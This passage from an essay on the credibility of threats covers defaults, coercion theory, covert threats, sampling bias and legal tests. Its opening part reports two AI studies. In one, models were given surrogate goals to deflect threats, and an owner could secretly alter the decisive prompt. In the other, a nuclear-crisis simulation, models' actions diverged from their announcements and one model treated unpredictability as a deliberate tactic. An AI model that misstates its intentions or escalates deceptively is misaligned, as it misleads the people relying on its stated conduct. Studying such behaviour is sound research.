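Simply telling the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training them on examples and splitting the task into three prompts both worked much better, and about equally well. In the three-prompt method, the model was prompted first to check whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then to translate it into the ordinary threat, and finally to make a decision. The last prompt included only the ordinary threat, so the model couldn't refuse on the grounds that nothing real was at stake.

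The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether models started protecting money from fire in general. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while the trained model's choices changed by about 9.

These results don't show how readily models normally give in to threats, because the researchers rewrote their prompts to get more varied behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in, while others often gave in to pointless threats (such as spending 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas) as readily as to real ones. The researchers also used models from 2023 and 2024, and didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal. In practice, a threatener might doubt it, because an owner who used the three-step method could secretly change the last prompt to "refuse".

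### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how AI models make threats and judge those of others. Three models released in 2025 played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew this was an accident.

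The models also rated each other's credibility, judging whether a rival's recent actions matched its announcements and whether it followed through on its stated goals (its resolve). The table's win counts exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Recent announcements rated highly credible | Resolve rated highly credible | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
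|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 46% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 51% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 26% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 received the best ratings for resolve but lost every game that had no deadline. Its rivals expected it to act on its stated intentions, but these were usually to show restraint, so its credibility made it easier to predict without making it more threatening.

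Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of this but didn't adjust. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, and its rivals trusted it least. Human leaders who tried to look mad have a similarly poor record.

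Past behaviour was a poor predictor when the incentives changed. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear strike, which the simulation's accident rule turned into all-out war.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included strikes as well as threats. To judge whether the threats had any effect, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after other actions. The models also never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing, and even a credible threat can't extract anything from an opponent that never concedes.

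I am cautious about applying these results to real crises or newer models. The tournament was small, and the effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from the rest of each scenario. Some scenarios also included a warning that a model's opportunity might not come again, which encourages risk-taking. The models were also playing a game that could be won, and nuclear strikes in it killed no one.

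## Why credibility is hard to define in real extortion

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann calls credibility "hard to grasp" in real cases, where extortion is also hard to separate from trade and from legitimate threats such as criminal prosecution. The button example avoids these difficulties by assuming that Alice names a sum and a harm, that pressing costs her exactly 500 dollars, and that Bob would have kept his 10,000 dollars if she had never contacted him. Real targets are often unsure of all of these.

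### What would have happened without the threat

The *default outcome* is what would have happened without the threat. Armstrong uses it in *Extortion and trade negotiations* to state when a demand is extortion:

1. The threatener likes the target's surrender better than any other outcome.
2. The target likes surrender less than the default.
3. The threatener likes carrying out the threat less than dropping it, and less than the default.
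4. The target likes having the threat carried out less than the default.

Alice's demand meets all four conditions. The last one separates extortion from ordinary bargaining, in which people constantly threaten to walk away. A car buyer who walks away because the price is too high leaves the dealer no worse off than if she had never come in.

If a credible threat is one that the threatener would want to carry out after a refusal, the third condition makes credible extortion in a single encounter impossible by definition. For example, a blackmailer who could profit by selling his photographs to a newspaper would not count as an extortionist.

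Three of the four conditions mention the default, so people who disagree about the default will disagree about what is extortion. Suppose Alice and Bob can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split, and Alice says she will walk out unless she gets 80. If the default is no deal, Bob gains 20 dollars by accepting and loses nothing if she leaves, so she is just driving a hard bargain. But suppose they had almost settled on 50 each and both regard that as the default. Accepting now costs Bob 30 dollars, her walking out costs each of them 50, and the same threat meets all four conditions. Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, treats this difference in the default as what separates extortion from an ultimatum about a deal.

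Pay disputes show how hard it can be to settle on a default. In Armstrong's example, management wants to cut pay. The union says the default is the company's long-standing policy of paying decently. Management says the default is a profitable company, which in a declining industry means declining pay. If pay is $1,000 a week and management proposes $900, a union that threatens to strike is either protecting what its members already have or demanding an extra $100 under threat of harm, depending on the default. If the two sides roughly agree on $950, that may become the default for the next round.

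This affects credibility because workers have to judge what management would do anyway. Suppose the company says it will close the plant unless pay falls. If it would close the plant at current pay even without negotiations, it is giving a warning, and the workers only need to check its accounts. If it would rather keep the plant open, they need some other reason to believe it. The company therefore gains by presenting its threat as something it would do anyway. Armstrong describes a negotiator who does this by saying, as if asking for help, that he may not be able to control his army once it arrives.

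The Cuban missile crisis had at least two defaults. Americans assumed Cuba would have no nuclear missiles, while Soviet leaders assumed a country could put missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Armstrong adds that once Soviet ships were heading for the blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war. In that case almost nothing could count as extortion, because no threat could make the other side worse off than the default.

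### Predicted and deserved treatment

Many philosophers define coercion by comparing the target's situation with a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces this approach to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. For Nozick, a threat would leave the target worse off than the expected course of events, and "expected" means both what would probably happen and what morality requires.

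A proposal can be classed as a threat or an offer by comparing it with what would otherwise happen or with what ought to happen. The two comparisons usually agree, but in one of Nozick's examples they don't. A man beats his slave every morning. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what would otherwise have happened, but a threat compared with how the man ought to behave. Nozick uses whichever comparison the target would prefer as the normal course of events. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so Nozick calls the proposal a threat.

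Duty can also distinguish two proposals that look identical. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines someone who refuses to investigate a jewel theft unless the owner pays 1,000 dollars. A private investigator is allowed to do this, but a police detective is not, because the detective has a duty to investigate. If the local police never do anything without a bribe, we would predict that neither of them will investigate without payment.

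The law professor Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues for using prediction alone. He objects that Nozick never says what morality requires, and that banning a proposal does not prevent the bad conduct behind it. If the slave's owner could not make his proposal, he would carry on with the beatings. If the penalties for such conduct are too low, Elhauge says, the remedy is to raise them, though the law usually has good reasons not to, such as the risk of deterring desirable conduct too.

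Prediction alone can still leave a case unclear. White discusses *Bordenkircher v. Hayes*, in which a Kentucky prosecutor offered Paul Hayes five years in prison if he pleaded guilty to forgery. If Hayes refused, the prosecutor would also charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a life sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this because the prosecutor was entitled to bring the extra charge. The prosecutor was offering Hayes leniency if he would have brought that charge even without plea bargaining, and threatening him if he would not have. Only the prosecutor could have known which was true, and he may never have considered the question.

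Even when everyone agrees on the default, a formal definition can fail because of credibility. *Coercive Offers* sets out a test by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, which ranks three outcomes from the target's point of view: complying, refusing, and what would have happened without the proposal. A proposal is a threat if the target would most prefer not to have received it and least prefer to refuse it. For Bob, complying is worth 9,000 dollars, refusing is worth nothing, and receiving no proposal is worth 10,000 dollars, so Alice's message is a threat.

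*Coercive Offers* rejects the test because an offer that nobody wants is still an offer. The same objection applies to threats. If Bob thinks there is only a 5% chance that Alice will press the button, refusing is worth 9,500 dollars to him on average, more than complying. If we use that figure in Steiner's test, Alice's message stops being a threat because Bob doubts it. An unconvincing threat is surely still a threat, so a definition of threats should leave credibility out.

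### Hints

Many real threats leave out what will happen, who will do it or how to prevent it. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, a paper in the philosophy of language, distinguishes three kinds. A *conditional* threat names the harm and the act that would trigger it, as in "scream and I'll shoot". A *categorical* threat names only the harm, as in "I'll kill you", and leaves the listener to work out what would prevent it. A *covert* threat only hints that the speaker will do the harm. In one of Schiller's examples, two men are on opposite sides of a lawsuit. One gets up from lunch to see his lawyer, and the other, toying with a bottle of malt vinegar, tells him to be careful not to get any in his eye.

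Suppose a stranger buys a coffee in Bob's shop, remarks that the wiring looks old, and says that his cousin does safety inspections for 1,000 dollars. Bob first has to decide whether this is a threat. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that it is, and a 30% chance that a real racketeer would burn the shop down if he refused. Refusing then carries a 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, risk of a fire. If a fire would cost him 10,000 dollars, he should pay. If he thinks there is only a 30% chance that the remark was a threat, the risk falls to 9% and he should refuse. His decision changes because he is less sure that the stranger meant to threaten him, even though he still thinks a real racketeer would be just as likely to act.

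Schiller notes that speakers who leave the condition unsaid can deny having threatened anyone. This protects the racketeer from the police, so the threat is less risky to make. But it also makes backing down easy. If Bob refuses and nothing happens, the stranger can say that he was only talking about wiring, and he loses little of his reputation. If the shop burns down a year later, Bob may never know whether the stranger did it. We can't say how often people carry out such threats if we can't tell when they have made or kept one.

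White's example "Stay out of Malibu, or you'll be sorry" has a clear condition but no specified harm. The target has to estimate how likely the speaker is to act and how bad the act would be. A vague threat may frighten a timid person more than a precise one, but in Lupton's experiments, people found precise threats more credible.

According to Schiller, the aim of a threat is to convince the other person that the game has changed, so that an option they liked now brings retaliation. On this account, credibility is about appearances. This fits the stranger in the coffee shop, who has to make Bob see a new danger without describing it.

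### Motives that outsiders can't see

Whether Alice would want to press the button depends on whether pressing it would leave her worse off overall. Suppose she is Bob's former business partner. She wants 1,000 dollars that she believes he owes her, and she likes the thought of seeing him ruined. She might press the button if she values seeing him ruined enough, but Bob can't observe how much she values it, and Alice herself may not know until he refuses.

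Even seeing her choice wouldn't tell outsiders whether her threat had been credible. If she pressed, she might have done it because of an old grudge against Bob, out of anger at his refusal, or to frighten the next person. The grudge would give her no reason to carry out a threat against a stranger, but a wish to frighten people would.

Making a threat can create a reason to carry it out. Elhauge points out that people who fail to carry out a threat lose face, so they may do something they would never have considered if they had not threatened it. He also describes a loan shark who finds it useful to be the kind of man who punishes people severely. Such a man might kill a debtor in secret, even though that can't add to his reputation.

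Companies facing cyber extortion have the same difficulty. *Holding Data to Ransom* (Rohrs, 2017), a consultant's article written after the WannaCry ransomware attack, warns that attackers driven by ego, revenge or politics tend to be more persistent and malicious, and that their victims have less control over the outcome. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware displayed an ordinary ransom demand, but its makers could not restore the files of people who paid. The British and American governments later blamed the Russian military. The attackers probably wanted the damage itself, so it makes little sense to ask whether they would have wanted to carry out their threat.

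### Threats that nobody tests

A successful threat leaves no evidence of what the threatener would have done if the target had refused. Anderson remarks in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that kidnappers who have to carry out their threats have often already failed. Muggers and police officers rarely have to prove that they are serious, because their targets know what other muggers and police officers have done. The conditions Anderson lists for a credible threat include that people commonly carry out such acts, that this threatener resembles those who did, and that the target can't easily escape or retaliate.

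Targets therefore learn mostly from threats that other people refused, which are a biased sample. Suppose 600 people make convincing threats and 400 make unconvincing ones. Of the 600, 80% would act if refused, and 95% of their targets pay. Of the 400, only 10% would act if refused, and only 10% of their targets pay.

| | Convincing threats | Unconvincing threats | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
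| Target pays | 570 | 40 | 610 |
| Target refuses | 30 | 360 | 390 |
| Threatener acts after a refusal | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Threateners who would have acted if every target had refused | 480 | 40 | 520 |

Although 52% of the threateners were serious, a researcher who looks at the 390 refusals may conclude that most threats are bluffs, because threateners acted in only 15% of those cases. A convincing threat was eight times as likely to be serious, but most of the 60 threats that people carried out were unconvincing. A researcher who looks only at those 60 may therefore decide that convincing threats are less dangerous.

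Separating the two kinds of threat would reveal the 80% rate, but that rate would be based on only 30 refusals. It would also be accurate only if the targets who refused were typical. If some refused because they had evidence that their threatener was bluffing, the true rate among the other 570 would be higher.

News reports add a bias in the other direction. DW's *Blackmailing to make a quick buck* (2017) quotes the crisis researcher Frank Roselieb, who says people report 7,500 to 8,000 cases of blackmail in Germany every year. The public hears about very few of them. One exception was a man's threat to poison baby food in supermarkets unless a company paid him millions of euros.

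Suppose the public in the made-up example hears about all 60 threats that people carried out, but only 2% of the other 940. It then knows of about 79 threats, 76% of which were carried out. A newspaper reader who generalized correctly from those cases would think that extortionists usually carry out their threats, while a researcher who did the same from a complete list of refusals would think that they usually bluff.

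### What courts ask instead

Courts sometimes have to decide whether words were a threat without knowing whether the speaker would have acted. The U.S. constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect *true threats*, which are serious statements, rather than jokes or exaggerations, that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts as she blocked the old ones. Some of his messages suggested he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her performances.

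Colorado convicted Billy Counterman because a reasonable person would have found his messages to a singer threatening. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the state also had to show something about his state of mind. It would have been enough to show that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would take his messages as threats of violence. The state didn't have to prove that he intended to threaten her, let alone hurt her. According to the Court, whether a statement is a threat depends on "what the statement conveys" to the person who receives it.

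This rule fits the harm that the Court wanted to prevent, since fear disrupts a person's life whether or not the speaker is bluffing. Anderson gives another reason to take bluffs seriously. If Henry falsely tells you that someone else plans to kill you, he has lied to you, but if he falsely but convincingly says that he will kill you himself, he has used his power to hurt you to limit what you can do. Anderson compares this to the difference between fraud and robbery. But the rule covers violent statements in general, and the singer's case involved no demand, so a court can't use the rule to decide which bargains are extortion.

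Contract law has to make that distinction. Suppose a builder has agreed to fit Bob's kitchen for 10,000 dollars, but halfway through he threatens to leave unless Bob pays 11,000. Bob agrees, and later asks a court to cancel the extra charge. The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar proposed that the court enforce the new price if the threat was credible. If the builder really would have quit, a rule against enforcing the new price would have left Bob with a half-finished kitchen.

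Elhauge argues that the court should instead ask whether the threat is *contrived*, meaning that the threatener would not have done the act if nobody could make the threat. If the builder's costs have risen so much that he would have left anyway, his warning is uncontrived, and the higher price helps both parties. If he is threatening to leave only to get more money, the threat is contrived and the court should cancel the charge, whether or not he would have left.

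Elhauge's main point is that a threat can be both contrived and credible. A builder who threatens to leave a job might really do so to protect his reputation for carrying out threats, or because he has deliberately taken on debts that make finishing the job unprofitable. A threat may also work with very little credibility. In one example, someone holds a gun to your head and demands that you change a contract. Even if you correctly think there is only a 1% chance they will shoot, you will probably sign. A court that enforced such agreements would encourage people to obtain them at gunpoint.

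Using credibility as the legal test can also be circular, because whether a threat is credible can depend on what courts enforce. Suppose leaving costs the builder 500 dollars but makes a later customer give in to a similar demand for 1,000. If courts enforce such payments, leaving is worthwhile, so his threat is credible and, under the test, courts should enforce them. If courts don't enforce them, leaving gains him nothing, so his threat isn't credible and courts shouldn't enforce them. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar acknowledge this problem.

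Elhauge's test also differs from Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. If Alice has already set a timer that she can't stop, Schelling would say she is in effect warning Bob. Elhauge would call her threat contrived, because she would never have set the timer if she couldn't have told Bob about it. Elhauge's answer seems better for a court, which should not reward Alice for using a timer.

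Defaults are still difficult to establish under this test. A court has to decide whether the builder would have left in an imaginary world without threats, rather than how likely he was to leave after Bob refused. Elhauge suggests looking for reasons that would have applied in that world, such as higher costs. Such reasons are easier to find for a builder, who keeps accounts, than for Alice, who has a grudge.

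### Four definitions and four cases

If we set the law aside, whether a threat is credible still depends on which of the usual definitions we use. *Willing to act* means the threatener would prefer to carry out the threat if the target refused. *Believed* means the target thinks the threatener is likely enough to act that paying is worthwhile. *Bound to act* means an earlier step has made backing down impossible or damaging for the threatener. *Known for acting* means the threatener has a record of carrying out threats. Four hypothetical cases follow.

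- A robber shows a bank clerk a bomb that would kill them both. He wants to live. The clerk thinks there is a 2% chance that he will set it off and hands over the money.
- Alice has ruined three people with her button, but it has since broken. Bob has heard about the three and doesn't know that it is broken, so he pays.
- Alice has a working button and a grudge, and would gladly use it. She has backed down twice before, so Bob thinks she is bluffing and refuses. She presses it.
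- Alice sets a timer as a bluff and plans to stop it just before noon. Bob guesses this and refuses. The switch jams, and the timer ruins him.

| Case | Willing to act | Believed | Bound to act | Known for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber with a bomb | No | Yes | No | No |
| Broken button | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grudge that Bob doubts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jammed timer | No | No | Yes | No |

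The target pays in the two cases with a "yes" under "believed". Refusal leads to ruin in the two cases with a "yes" under "willing to act" or "bound to act". So a definition based on belief helps explain why people pay, but someone deciding whether to refuse wants to know what will happen if they do. A threatener's record is evidence about this, but it misleads Bob when the button is broken or when Alice has finally decided to act.

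The robber can't have a record of carrying out such a threat, because anyone who has done so is dead. But people can make a threat believable without any record of their own. Coveware's *Phantom incident extortion scam threatens release of corporate PII* (2019) describes scammers who claim to have stolen a company's data and include a real email address or a list of user accounts as proof, though they have nothing more to release. They rely on what the victim has heard about real thieves, much as impostors rely on the mafia's reputation.

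The jammed timer is the hardest case to classify. Alice would have stopped it if she could, so in one sense she was unwilling to carry out the threat. But once the switch had jammed, she had no choice left, and if we describe the game accurately, her threat doesn't depend on her acting against her interests. On Schiller's account, a fact that neither player knows or ought to know is not part of their game, even if it affects what happens to them. The threat is then empty in the game Alice and Bob think they are playing, even though the running timer makes it certain to be carried out.
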